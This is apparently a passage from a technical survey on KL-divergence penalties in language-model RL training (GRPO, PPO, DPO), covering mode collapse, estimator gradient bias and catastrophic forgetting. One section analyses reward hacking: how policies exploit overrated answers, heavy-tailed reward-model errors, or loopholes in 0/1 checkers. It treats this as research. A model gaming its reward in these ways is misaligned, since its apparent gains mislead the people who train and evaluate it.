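Writing the reward as $\beta\log e^{r/\beta}$ lets us combine it with the logarithm in the penalty:

$$
F(\pi) = -\beta\sum_y \pi(y)\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}} = \beta\log Z - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*), \qquad \pi^*(y) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}}{Z}.
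$$

$Z$ is the number that makes the probabilities in $\pi^*$ add up to one, and it doesn't depend on $\pi$. The last KL term is never negative and is zero only when $\pi = \pi^*$. The best policy is therefore the starting model with each probability multiplied by $e^{r/\beta}$ and rescaled.

Bayes' rule has the same form, since it multiplies a prior probability by a likelihood and rescales the result. In 2022, Korbak and colleagues proposed treating the starting model as the prior and the reward as evidence about which answers are good, with $\beta$ setting how strongly that evidence counts. Without a penalty there is no prior, and any policy that gives only the highest-reward answers is optimal.

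Dividing $\pi^*$ for one answer by $\pi^*$ for another removes $Z$:

$$
\frac{\pi^*(a)}{\pi^*(b)} = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(b)}\; e^{(r(a)-r(b))/\beta}.
$$

If two answers earn the same reward, the exponential is 1 whatever the value of $\beta$, and their probabilities keep the ratio they had in the starting model. Lowering $\beta$ therefore doesn't make a rare correct answer more likely relative to a common one with the same reward. When rewards differ even slightly, a small $\beta$ changes the ratio between two answers by a huge factor. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, conclude that under common settings, the policy that training aims for has little variety.

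In the three-answer example, $\beta \approx 0.27$ gives an accuracy of 99% and leaves the first correct answer six times as likely as the second. If the second answer earns 1.1 instead of 1, it becomes the most likely answer only when $e^{0.1/\beta}$ exceeds 6, which requires $\beta$ below about 0.056. At $\beta = 0.1$, the first answer is still 2.2 times as likely as the second. At $\beta = 0.01$, the second is 3,700 times as likely as the first. The same 0.1 difference in reward can therefore have a small or very large effect, depending on $\beta$.

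These values don't carry over directly to GRPO, which divides rewards by their standard deviation within the group. With rewards of 0 and 1 and 99% accuracy, that standard deviation is about 0.1, so a $\beta$ of 0.04 has roughly the same effect as a $\beta$ of 0.004 would with unscaled rewards.

The same formula can exaggerate a mild human preference. Suppose 60% of people prefer one answer to another and the starting model gives both equally often. A reward model fitted to those choices assigns rewards that differ by $\log(0.6/0.4) \approx 0.41$. The best policy reproduces the 60–40 split when $\beta = 1$, but gives the preferred answer 98% of the time when $\beta = 0.1$. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (2024) adds that the penalty passes on the starting model's bias, and calls the extreme case, in which the model always gives one answer and never the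 other, "preference collapse".

When correct answers earn equal rewards, the best policy is exactly as lopsided among them as the starting model was. The penalty preserves a lack of variety but doesn't add to it, so the title of GX-Chen and colleagues' paper is a little too strong for this case. Their remedy, MARA, raises the rewards of good answers that the starting model rarely gives, until all good answers have the same probability in $\pi^*$. In the example, the second answer would need a bonus of $\beta\log 6$, which is 0.48 at $\beta = 0.27$ but only 0.0018 at $\beta = 0.001$. They report more variety with no loss of quality in language models and in a model that designs molecules.

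### Why training can miss this policy

The formula for $\pi^*$ describes where training should end, but training may end somewhere else. Without a penalty, exact gradient ascent raised the probability ratio between the two correct answers from 6:1 to 33:1 by the time accuracy reached 99%. With a penalty, the objective has a single best policy, so training should eventually bring the ratio back to 6:1. Sinha and colleagues describe the penalty as only opposing the pressure toward collapse, and therefore needing careful tuning. The example supports this description. At a ratio of 33:1 and $\beta = 0.001$, the push increasing the ratio is about 70 times as strong as the penalty's pull to reduce it, so the ratio keeps growing long after most people would have stopped training.

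A network may also be unable to represent $\pi^*$. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) examines this case for rewards of 0 and 1. The training objective then ranks the policies that the network can represent by their accuracy minus $\beta$ times their reverse KL. Suppose only two policies are available. One keeps both correct answers, in a ratio of 6 to 1, and is right 99% of the time, with a reverse KL of 0.31. The other keeps only the first and is right 99.5% of the time, with a reverse KL of 0.48. The second policy ranks higher whenever $\beta$ is below about 0.029, though it is only half a percentage point more accurate. As $\beta$ shrinks, a smaller gain in accuracy is enough to favor dropping a correct answer. The paper's prediction about language models is qualitative and doesn't include an estimate of how often real networks face such a choice.

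*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* proves that the best policy's gain in reward over the starting model equals $\beta$ times the sum of the reverse and forward KL. In the three-answer example, at 99% accuracy and 6 to 1, the two divergences are 0.31 and 0.78. Multiplying their sum by $\beta = 0.267$ gives 0.29, which matches the 29-point rise in accuracy. The paper also rewrites the gain so that it can be estimated using only samples from the starting model, which gives the highest reward possible at any KL. On a summarization task with a 1-billion-parameter model and a safety task with a 7-billion-parameter model, PPO, GRPO and DPO all stayed well below that limit. Best-of-N, which generates N answers and keeps the one with the highest reward, came close to it without any training, although it needed almost 10,000 answers per prompt at the high end. KL therefore measures how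 far a model has moved, but not how close its reward is to the highest possible at that distance.

### The estimate in the GRPO loss

Training code estimates the KL divergence from sampled tokens. The estimate in the GRPO loss, $D = \pi_{\text{ref}}/\pi_\theta - \log(\pi_{\text{ref}}/\pi_\theta) - 1$, is usually called K3. Averaged over tokens from the current policy, $D$ equals the reverse KL. But training uses the gradient of $D$, and Tang and Munos (2025), in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL*, show that this is not, on average, the gradient of reverse KL. The derivation takes three lines:

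$$
\begin{aligned}
\nabla D &= \Big(1-\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}}{\pi_\theta}\Big)\nabla\log\pi_\theta ,\\
\mathbb{E}_{\pi_\theta}[\nabla D] &= 0 - \sum_y \pi_\theta(y)\,\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}{\pi_\theta(y)}\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y) = -\sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y) ,\\
&= \nabla\sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}{\pi_\theta(y)} = \nabla\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,\pi_\theta).
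\end{aligned}
$$

The zero in the second line is the same fact that allows a baseline: $\nabla\log\pi_\theta$ averages to zero over the policy's own samples. The result is the gradient of forward KL. (Tang and Munos call this direction "reverse", so their names are the other way round.)

The error arises because changing the weights changes both the number computed for each sample and which samples the model produces. Automatic differentiation, the standard way to compute gradients, treats the sampled token as fixed and so accounts only for the first effect. The simplest estimate of reverse KL, called K1, is $\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})$. Its gradient is $\nabla\log\pi_\theta$, which averages to zero over the model's samples, so as a loss term K1 adds noise but no penalty. K3 is K1 plus a correction, $\pi_{\text{ref}}/\pi_\theta - 1$, that averages to zero and was meant only to reduce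 noise. The whole effect of the penalty in GRPO comes from that correction, which Tang and Munos call "completely incidental".

This is a hidden objective in the strict sense, because forward KL leads to a different best policy. Maximizing expected reward minus $\beta$ times forward KL gives

$$
\pi_{\text{fwd}}(y) = \frac{\beta\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}{\lambda - r(y)},
$$

where $\lambda$ is the number, larger than any reward, that makes the probabilities add up to one. Equally rewarded answers keep their starting ratio here too, since they have the same denominator. But with both correct answers earning 1 and $\beta = 0.27$, accuracy is only 93%, compared with 99% under reverse KL. Reaching 99% requires $\beta \approx 0.034$.

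The two penalties also respond differently to small differences in reward. In the following table, the rewards are 1, 1.1 and 0.

| $\beta$ | Reverse KL: answers 1, 2 and 3 | Forward KL: answers 1, 2 and 3 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.27 | 0.798, 0.193, 0.010 | 0.719, 0.215, 0.066 |
| 0.1 | 0.688, 0.312, under 0.001 | 0.496, 0.477, 0.027 |
| 0.04 | 0.330, 0.670, under 0.001 | 0.228, 0.761, 0.011 |
| 0.01 | under 0.001, over 0.999, under 0.001 | 0.059, 0.938, 0.003 |

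Under forward KL, the second answer overtakes the first at $\beta \approx 0.097$ instead of 0.056. As $\beta$ falls further, the first answer's probability declines roughly in proportion to $\beta$, while under reverse KL it declines exponentially. Forward KL therefore leaves more probability on the inferior answers at small $\beta$, including the wrong one.

This comparison treats an answer as a single choice. In an answer of many tokens, GRPO applies the estimate at each position, but the current policy wrote the preceding tokens. Tang and Munos point out that the sum of these token-level gradients is not the gradient of forward KL, or of any other standard divergence, between whole answers. The sum also leaves out how an early token affects the KL of later ones. The table is therefore a guide to the direction of the effect, not a prediction for a real model.

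### Corrected versions and whether they matter

Several corrections exist. Half the square of K1, called K2, is a biased estimate of the divergence but has the right gradient for a single token, as *EMA Policy Gradient* (2026) also derives. According to *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026), the K3+ option in the training library verl returns the value of K3 but uses the gradient of K2. That gradient is unbiased only if the current policy generated the answers. For answers from a slightly older policy, one can multiply K3 by the probability ratio before differentiating. The ratio contains the current policy's probability, so its gradient includes the effect on sampling that automatic differentiation would otherwise omit.

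PPO-style RLHF avoids the problem by subtracting K1 from the reward and treating the result as a fixed number, so the policy gradient accounts for the sampling effect. This gives the correct gradient of reverse KL for whole answers as well as single tokens.

Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025), in *A Comedy of Estimators*, tested whether these details change the trained model. They trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on the MATH dataset of competition problems, using RLOO to compute advantages from five answers per prompt, all sampled from the current policy. They varied the estimator (K1 or K3), where it was applied (in the reward or in the loss) and $\beta$.

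| Estimate | Place | Gradient of reverse KL | Training |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| K1 | reward | correct | stable |
| K1 | loss | zero on average | unstable |
| K3 | reward | biased | collapsed |
| K3 | loss | biased | stable |

With K1 in the loss, which should behave like no penalty plus noise, the Qwen runs became unstable at $\beta$ = 0.1 and 1, and the Llama runs at every value tried except 0.1. The runs with K3 in the reward did worse and collapsed. The gradient of this penalty may explain the collapse. For a single token, it is the gradient of reverse KL *minus* the gradient of forward KL. Close to the starting model these nearly cancel, so the penalty barely restrains the policy. Farther away, the forward KL term pushes the policy to drop answers that the starting model gives.

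K1 in the reward also produced better models on mathematics and on college physics, chemistry and biology questions, averaged over three seeds. This is useful evidence because the reward and the rest of the algorithm stayed the same. The usual GRPO arrangement, with K3 in the loss, still trained stably, so a wrong gradient doesn't necessarily make training unstable.

### Forward and reverse KL in experiments

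GX-Chen and colleagues find that variety depends mainly on $\beta$ and on how differences in reward compare with differences in starting probability. Many researchers expect forward KL to preserve variety because of a textbook result about fitting a simple distribution to a target with several peaks. Minimizing reverse KL tends to select one peak, while minimizing forward KL tends to cover them all. GX-Chen and colleagues argue that this intuition doesn't carry over to the penalty. In the textbook result, the KL divergence measures the distance to the target, whereas the penalty measures the distance to the starting model.

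In *Beyond Mode Collapse*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) apply the textbook argument about reverse KL to the reward itself. They show that maximizing reward plus a small entropy bonus is the same as minimizing reverse KL to a reward-weighted distribution, and they blame GRPO's loss of variety on this. However, if several answers tie for the highest reward, that distribution gives them all equal probability, so the argument doesn't explain why a policy would settle on one. Their alternative, DMPO, pushes the policy's relative probabilities within each group of sampled answers toward the reward-weighted ones. It scored 43.9% for solution quality on hard combinatorial problems, against GRPO's 40.1%. Because DMPO uses squared error in place of forward KL for stability, this result is weak evidence about the effect of KL direction.

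Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *The Choice of Divergence*, make a more direct comparison. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to write SQL database queries and tested each model on Bird, the benchmark that matched the training data; Spider, a second SQL benchmark; and mathematics problems unrelated to the training. They measured Pass@16, the share of problems for which at least one of 16 answers is correct.

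| Percentage correct | Starting model | GRPO, no penalty | Reverse KL | Forward KL |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bird, one answer | 42.4 | 58.5 | 60.0 | 60.4 |
| Bird, Pass@16 | 75.0 | 67.7 | 71.8 | 71.6 |
| Spider, Pass@16 | 93.2 | 80.6 | 80.6 | 85.7 |
| Mathematics, average over 8 to 64 answers | 60.4 | 52.4 | 48.5 | 61.0 |

On Bird, the two directions of the penalty were practically tied, and both preserved more variety than training without a penalty. But on other tasks, models trained with the forward version forgot far less than those trained with the reverse.

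The forward-KL method also rehearsed old successes, though, and this could explain the result just as well as the direction of KL could. Before training, the model tried every prompt eight times. On prompts it usually solved, the method ignored the reward and trained only on stored correct answers from the starting model. On all other prompts it used the reward without any penalty. It is also strange that reverse KL did worse on mathematics than no penalty, since the penalty is meant to keep the model close to where it started. The same happened when the Llama model was trained on mathematics: average scores over many attempts were 51.8 without a penalty, 49.6 with reverse KL and 54.4 with forward KL. On the stronger Qwen2.5-Math-7B, reverse KL scored slightly higher than no penalty (68.0 against 67.7), and forward KL scored 70.4.

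The same paper also tested a penalty based on Jensen-Shannon divergence, a compromise between the two directions. Applying it to every prompt, instead of only those the model had mastered, raised Pass@16 on Bird from 72.4 to 76.6, above the starting model, but lowered accuracy with a single answer from 62.8 to 57.4, below plain GRPO.

### What a stronger penalty preserves

d'Aliberti, Abdulhai and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR*, varied the strength of the penalty on tasks where a program can tell different correct solutions apart. Their measure of variety is the probability that two correct answers to the same problem are different solutions. In the three-answer example it would be 0.24 at 6 to 1 and 0.06 at 33 to 1. They trained Qwen2.5-0.5B, a very small model, with Dr. GRPO and six values of $\beta$ from 0.001 to 0.3.

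Without a penalty, variety fell almost to zero in all five task families. The effect of adding one depended on the task. On PantryPlan, a constrained planning task with ingredients, the starting model already scored 0.91 for variety. With the penalty at $\beta = 0.3$, the trained model scored 0.93 and solved 82.5% of problems within eight attempts. On MathIR, a set of algebra problems with several routes to the answer, the model trained with the same $\beta$ scored only 0.10 for variety and had a success rate of 20.7%.

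Replay, the comparison method, stores one example of each correct solution found during training and keeps training on all of them equally. On MathIR it reached 81.6% success, with even less variety (0.04). On PantryPlan it did worse than the penalty on both measures. These results fit the formula for $\pi^*$. A penalty can only preserve the variety that the starting model has, and if the starting model rarely solves a problem, a strong penalty mostly preserves its failures. Replay is limited by which correct solutions the model happens to find during training.

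Wang, Shen and colleagues (2025) reach a similar conclusion from theory in *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning*. They study a model that has to find paths through a network of points. When trained with policy gradient and no KL penalty, the model keeps losing variety even after it gets every training problem right. Adding the penalty preserves variety but sometimes lowers accuracy.

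A weak penalty may not prevent a drop in accuracy late in training either. Huang, Xu and Li (2026), in *All Work and No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy*, found that accuracy improved and then dropped abruptly in long runs of GRPO, DAPO and GSPO, and in GRPO with a KL or Jensen-Shannon penalty. They prove that a fixed penalty of either type cannot stop the model from concentrating on one strategy if that strategy's reward exceeds the next best by a large enough margin relative to $\beta$. For KL, this follows from the ratio formula above. The proof doesn't cover strategies with exactly equal rewards, so it can't explain every case of lost variety.

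### Does the penalty prevent reward hacking?

Suppose a learned reward model in the three-answer example gives a reward of 1.1 to the third answer, which is wrong, and 1 to each of the two correct answers. Before training, the policy is right 70% of the time. The best policy under reverse KL is right 62% of the time at $\beta = 0.27$ and only 16% of the time at $\beta = 0.04$. The penalty does not depend on which high rewards are mistakes. A larger $\beta$ limits the damage, but no value makes the policy right more often than the starting model.

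Gao and colleagues found in 2022 that optimizing harder against an imperfect reward model eventually makes answers worse by the true standard. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* gives an exact formula for the loss. If the learned reward is the true reward plus an error, the resulting policy is the ideal policy with each answer's probability multiplied by $e^{\text{error}/\beta}$ and then rescaled. Before rescaling, overrating an answer by 0.2 multiplies its probability by about 7 at $\beta = 0.1$ and about 22,000 at $\beta = 0.02$.

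The same theory supports averaging several reward models, which cancels their independent errors. Averaging doesn't remove shared errors, which reward models built from the same base model often have. The paper includes no experiments on reward hacking, so the formula describes ideal optimization, not what PPO or GRPO would do.

A penalty can fail completely when extreme errors in the reward are common enough. Kwa and colleagues showed this in 2024 for "heavy-tailed" errors, which become less likely as they grow, but more slowly than exponentially. Suppose the chance that the starting model gives an answer overrated by more than $s$ is $1/s^2$. Answers overrated by more than a million then have a total probability of $10^{-12}$. A policy can behave like the starting model 99.9% of the time and give one of those answers the remaining 0.1%. Its reverse KL is only about 0.02, but its average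 reward rises by at least 1,000 without any real improvement. Giving even more overrated answers, rarely enough, can raise the average reward without limit while keeping the KL arbitrarily small, so no fixed $\beta$ prevents this failure.

If large errors in the reward are as rare as in a normal distribution, a policy with a small KL divergence from the starting model can gain only a little reward from errors, because the KL divergence needed to reach large errors grows faster than the reward they bring. The gain is also limited for a checker that only gives 0 or 1, because its errors can't exceed 1. The policy may still come to use a loophole in such a checker almost every time, since a reward difference of 1 is enough to outweigh a very low starting probability when the penalty weight $\beta$ is small.

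Early stopping offers much the same protection as the penalty. Müller and Cayci showed that the two are exactly equivalent under natural gradient ascent. Both depend on someone noticing in time that answers are getting worse.

### Why reasoning recipes drop it

The main argument for the penalty is weaker with verifiable rewards, because there is no learned reward model to exploit. Dropping the penalty also saves the memory and computation needed to run a reference model. A model that has to learn long chains of reasoning may need to move far from its starting point, which the penalty discourages.

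*SAGE* (2026) describes several methods meant to increase variety, including removing the penalty, replacing reverse KL with forward KL, and reducing $\beta$ during training. These changes can help a model solve more problems when it has many attempts. But according to *SAGE*, they often make training unstable and lead to reward hacking or lower accuracy on a single attempt.

Li, Zhou and colleagues found the opposite on Bird, where removing reverse KL reduced variety. The difference probably comes from the starting model. The penalty protects useful answers that the starting model already gives, but makes useful answers that it almost never gives harder to learn.

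Shah and colleagues found that the penalty can stabilize asynchronous training, where the model that writes the answers can be many updates behind the one that learns from them. This holds even though none of the penalty estimates they tested has an unbiased gradient in that setting.

The effect of dropping the penalty also depends on how strong the penalty was. At $\beta = 0.001$, the best policy for the three-answer example gives wrong answers with negligible probability, and a reward difference of 0.01 outweighs a 6-to-1 ratio in starting probabilities by a factor of more than 3,000. Lowering $\beta$ from 0.001 to zero changes little except the preference among answers with exactly equal reward, and even that change takes very long training to appear. Lowering it from 0.27 to zero removes a meaningful constraint, although a model trained on its own answers may stay fairly close to its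 starting point anyway.

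## Training on the model's own answers or on fixed data

GRPO, PPO and RLOO train a model on answers it has just written. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains it on a fixed set of answers, usually written by people or another model, and raises the probability of every token in them. The SFT loss for one answer is $-\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$, so its update has the same form as a policy gradient in which every answer has an advantage of 1, and differs mainly in where the answers come from.

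An on-policy update can only shift probability among answers that the model already produces, because it learns only from the model's own samples. If a correct answer has a probability of one in a million, a group of 16 samples will almost never include it, but a single copy in an SFT dataset raises its probability on every pass. On-policy training can still change the model a lot over many steps, because each new policy samples answers that were rarer under the previous one.

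Suppose we sample from the starting policy in the three-answer example, throw away the wrong answers and fit a new policy exactly to the rest. The two correct answers keep their ratio of 6 to 1, as they do under natural gradient ascent. For any policy $q$ that gives only correct answers,

$$
\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,\pi_0) = \mathrm{KL}\big(q\,\|\,\pi_0(\cdot\mid\text{correct})\big) - \log 0.7 ,
$$

where $\pi_0$ is the starting model and 0.7 is its accuracy. The first term on the right is zero only if $q$ keeps the starting proportions, so this procedure finds the closest policy that is always correct, at a divergence of 0.36. SFT instead ends wherever its data is. A dataset containing only the second answer, which started at 0.1, leads to a divergence of 2.30, and one containing only a correct answer that started at 0.0001 would lead to 9.2.

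*RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) proves that policy gradient with rewards of 0 and 1 converges to the closest always-correct policy the model can represent. The proof treats training as repeated rounds of this sampling and fitting, and assumes that every round fits the surviving answers exactly or with errors that have a finite sum. Ordinary gradient steps can break this assumption. Under exact gradient ascent in the three-answer example, the error shrinks in proportion to $1/t$, which has an infinite sum, and the policy ends up giving only the first answer. Its divergence is then 0.51, above the minimum of 0.36 but far below 2.30. On-policy training therefore favors nearby solutions, but less precisely than the theorem suggests.

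### The RL's Razor experiments

Shenfeld and colleagues tested whether staying close to the starting model also prevents catastrophic forgetting, in which a model loses old abilities as it learns new ones. They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on mathematics, chemistry questions and software tool use, and a 7-billion-parameter robot-control model on picking up a can. The language models learned either by SFT or by GRPO with a reward of 0 or 1 and no KL penalty. To measure forgetting, they tested the language models on six unrelated benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning, instruction following and coding, and the robot model on opening and closing drawers.

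A gentler training run learns less and usually forgets less, so the researchers trained dozens of models with different settings and compared the best trade-offs between learning and forgetting that each method could reach. With reinforcement learning, performance on the old tasks hardly changed as the models improved on the new one, whereas with SFT the models lost old abilities as they improved, most sharply in mathematics.

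They then built a much smaller version of the problem, on which they could train models to convergence hundreds of times. They first trained a small network to label handwritten digits and recognize items of clothing, using 500 images for each task. The digit task accepted any label of the right parity, so 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8 were all correct for a picture of a 4. They then trained the network further on digits alone and measured forgetting as the loss of accuracy on clothing. The reinforcement-learning reward checked only parity. One SFT dataset labelled every even digit 0 and every odd digit 1, and another used the labels 0 and 4 for even digits and 1 and 5 for odd ones.

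Forgetting followed a single curve when plotted against the forward KL divergence from the starting model, measured on the new task. The curve explained 96% of the variation across methods and settings. Reverse KL explained 93%, changes in the network's internal activations 52–55%, and changes in its weights 34–58%. In the language-model experiments, forward KL explained 71%.

Two further tests suggest that the SFT loss itself does not cause the extra forgetting. For each digit, the researchers calculated the distribution over correct labels that was closest to the starting model. SFT on labels drawn from this distribution caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning. SFT on the outputs of a network trained by reinforcement learning matched that network on both tasks.

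Reinforcement learning also lowers the probability of wrong answers, which SFT does not. To test whether this mattered, two more methods were run on the chemistry questions. One trained only on the model's own correct answers and behaved much like GRPO. The other, SimPO, trained on fixed pairs of correct and incorrect answers and behaved much like SFT. Using the model's own answers therefore seems to matter more than training on incorrect ones.

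### Replications and objections

Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025), in *Retaining by Doing*, found a similar gap in Llama and Qwen models with up to 8 billion parameters. They trained each model on one task and measured how much accuracy it lost on the others, on average. The SFT answers came from a 70-billion-parameter Llama model.

| Percentage points | SFT: gain on new task | SFT: loss elsewhere | GRPO: gain on new task | GRPO: loss elsewhere |
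| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 8B, instruction following | 25.2 | 27.8 | 18.4 | 3.4 |
| Llama 8B, general knowledge | 11.1 | 38.5 | 14.6 | −0.2 |
| Llama 8B, arithmetic puzzle | 25.5 | 36.4 | 60.4 | −0.5 |
| Qwen 7B, instruction following | 24.2 | 5.6 | 17.0 | 0.2 |
| Qwen 7B, general knowledge | 9.4 | 14.6 | 8.4 | 0.2 |
| Qwen 7B, arithmetic puzzle | 10.4 | 29.2 | 29.2 | −0.3 |

Removing GRPO's KL penalty made little difference, except for the Llama models trained on instruction following. Models trained with REINFORCE learned less than those trained with GRPO, but in most cases they forgot about as little.

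Chen and colleagues attribute the gap to the direction of the KL divergence. SFT minimizes forward KL to its data, while reinforcement learning with a KL penalty minimizes reverse KL to the best policy under that penalty. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) analyzes this difference in a model with one old behavior and one new one. SFT on new data alone eventually removes the old behavior, while mixing in a share $\lambda$ of old data preserves a share $\lambda$ of it. Minimizing reverse KL mostly preserves the old behavior, but the target already includes that behavior, which gives reinforcement learning an advantage. Chen and colleagues' explanation also depends on a KL penalty, which Shenfeld and colleagues didn't use.

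The evidence for the proposed link between KL and forgetting is weaker than the evidence for the gap itself. Chen and colleagues measured a correlation of only 0.52 across two small models, three methods and three tasks, which means a linear fit explains about 27% of the variation. *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026) reports a reinforcement-learning model that kept more of its old abilities than an SFT model, even though it had moved further in KL.

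Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization*, argue that the link might fail because it relies on KL measured on the new task's prompts. They prove that the drop in average reward on an old task is at most $B\sqrt{H\,\mathrm{KL}/2}$, where $B$ is the range of the reward, $H$ is the maximum answer length in tokens, and KL is the average divergence per token on the *old* task. With rewards between 0 and 1 and a maximum length of 100 tokens, an average KL of 0.0002 limits the drop to 0.1. KL on the new task gives no such guarantee unless the two tasks are similar.

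They also found substantial forgetting under reinforcement learning, though less than under SFT. A 4-billion-parameter vision-language model learned five recent tasks in sequence, including medical questions, navigation and financial charts. With GRPO, its average accuracy fell from 59.3%, measured right after each task, to 48.5% at the end of the sequence. With SFT, it fell from 62.8% to 40.3%.

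*Endogenous Forgetting in RL Post-Training* (2026) found forgetting even on the prompts used for training. As training on mathematics continued, the model kept improving on some problems but got worse at others. This limited its single-attempt accuracy and reduced the share of problems it could solve within 32 attempts.

### Separating the algorithm from the data

In the comparisons above, SFT and reinforcement learning trained on different answers. Shenfeld and colleagues took their SFT answers for mathematics from DeepSeek-R1 and those for chemistry from GPT-4o. Such answers contain another model's wording and habits as well as the solution, and SFT trains the model to reproduce all of it. *Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics* (2026) shows in a simple classifier that fitting the style of training examples can undo earlier learning even if every example is correct. A reward that checks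 only correctness does not depend on an answer's style.

Using the model's own answers isn't enough to prevent forgetting. Chen and colleagues also sampled five answers per prompt from the starting model, kept the correct ones and used them for SFT. In theory, this should produce the always-correct policy closest to the starting model. But a 1-billion-parameter Llama model trained this way on general knowledge lost 34.6 points on other tasks, compared with 0.3 for GRPO. This may be because repeated training on a few fixed answers teaches the model those particular answers instead of the distribution they came from. A lower learning rate reduced forgetting but also reduced accuracy on the new task. When new answers were generated at the start of each pass, SFT reached comparable or higher accuracy with little or no forgetting.

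Piskorz, Berthon and van der Schaar (2026), in *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?*, isolated the effect of the answers' source more cleanly. They used distillation, in which a small student model learns to match a larger teacher's probabilities for each next token. The student trained on either its own answers or the teacher's, with everything else unchanged. At a learning rate of $10^{-5}$, average performance on unrelated tasks changed by at most 1.3 points whichever answers it used. At $5\times10^{-5}$, it fell by 11.2 to 14.0 points. Training on its own answers helped the student generalize to harder arithmetic puzzles but did not reliably preserve its existing abilities.

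This is strong evidence against the claim that training on a model's own answers prevents forgetting by itself. It is weaker evidence against RL's Razor, which concerns the choice among many correct policies, because in distillation the teacher supplies only one target distribution. *Denser ≠ Better* (2026) makes a related theoretical point about models that learn from a version of themselves with extra information. If that teacher divides its probability among successful answers differently from the starting model, training moves the student further from the starting model than success requires. Assuming the KL–forgetting link, the paper concludes that the student also forgets more.

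Learning rate probably doesn't explain the whole gap between SFT and reinforcement learning either, since Shenfeld and colleagues tried five learning rates for each method. The current evidence best supports the view that reinforcement learning changes less outside the task because it both keeps drawing new training data from the current model and rewards only what the task requires.

### The same preferences with PPO and DPO

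Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) allows a closer comparison with PPO-based RLHF. Both can start from the same model and the same pairs of preferred and rejected answers, but DPO doesn't need a separate reward model or newly sampled answers.

DPO's derivation starts from the best policy under a reverse KL penalty, which is the starting model with each probability multiplied by $e^{r/\beta}$ and rescaled. Solving for the difference in reward between a preferred answer $y_w$ and a rejected answer $y_l$ gives

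$$
r(y_w)-r(y_l) = \beta\left[\log\frac{\pi^*(y_w)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w)} - \log\frac{\pi^*(y_l)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l)}\right].
$$

Substituting this into the reward model's predicted preference, $\sigma(r(y_w)-r(y_l))$, with the policy being trained in place of $\pi^*$, and taking the negative logarithm gives the DPO loss:

$$
\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w)} - \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l)}\right]\right).
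$$

DPO therefore also fits a reward model, but expresses it in terms of the policy's own probabilities. In the earlier example of a 60–40 preference, the DPO loss at $\beta = 0.1$ is lowest when the policy gives the preferred answer 98% of the time, as under PPO's objective. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) presented the method as a simpler replacement for reinforcement learning "without loss of generality" and reported results similar to or better than PPO's.

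### When the equivalence fails

DPO and PPO share an optimum only if the data covers every answer the policy might give. Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024) give a counterexample for incomplete data in *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* Suppose the starting model gives two answers half the time each and never gives a third, and the only comparison in the data prefers the first to the second. The DPO loss depends only on the ratio between the probabilities of the first two, so it reaches its minimum whenever the second has probability zero. A policy that gives the third answer 90% of the time and the first 10% therefore has the same DPO loss as one that always gives the first. PPO's KL penalty rules out the third answer because the starting model never gives it.

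A real language model gives every answer some tiny probability, so PPO's protection isn't absolute. If the reward model greatly overrates an unseen answer, PPO may train the model to give it. Still, *The Importance of Online Data* (2024) proves that DPO-like methods need data covering all possible answers, while online reinforcement learning methods such as PPO need data covering only the policies within a limited KL divergence of the starting model.

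The derivation also assumes that the networks can represent the right solution and that training finds it. *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (2025) reports that, under these conditions, DPO and RLHF approach the same solution by different paths and at different speeds. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (2025) constructs a case in which the policy has too little capacity to represent that solution. In this case, even with unlimited data and perfect optimization, DPO lowers the true reward below that of the starting model, while RLHF with an accurate reward model would raise it. DPO's result also depends on how often each pair appears in the data.

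PPO shares some of DPO's failures. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) gives an example with three possible answers and people whose preferences differ. Increasing the third answer's share of the data from 2% to 4% reverses DPO's ranking of the other two. A single reward model fitted to the same mixed choices would have the same problem, so PPO trained with that reward model would too.

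Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, argue that the equivalence also fails when the starting model strongly favors the rejected answer. If the model favors that answer by 100 to 1 in the 60–40 example, the best policy at $\beta = 0.1$ still favors it by 1.7 to 1, but this is the optimum for both methods when the data reflects the true split. Their proof treats each pair's label as fixed, which removes the disagreement among people that gives the DPO loss a finite optimum. Their result doesn't refute the original derivation, but it is a useful warning that training can reduce the loss and still leave the worse answer more likely.

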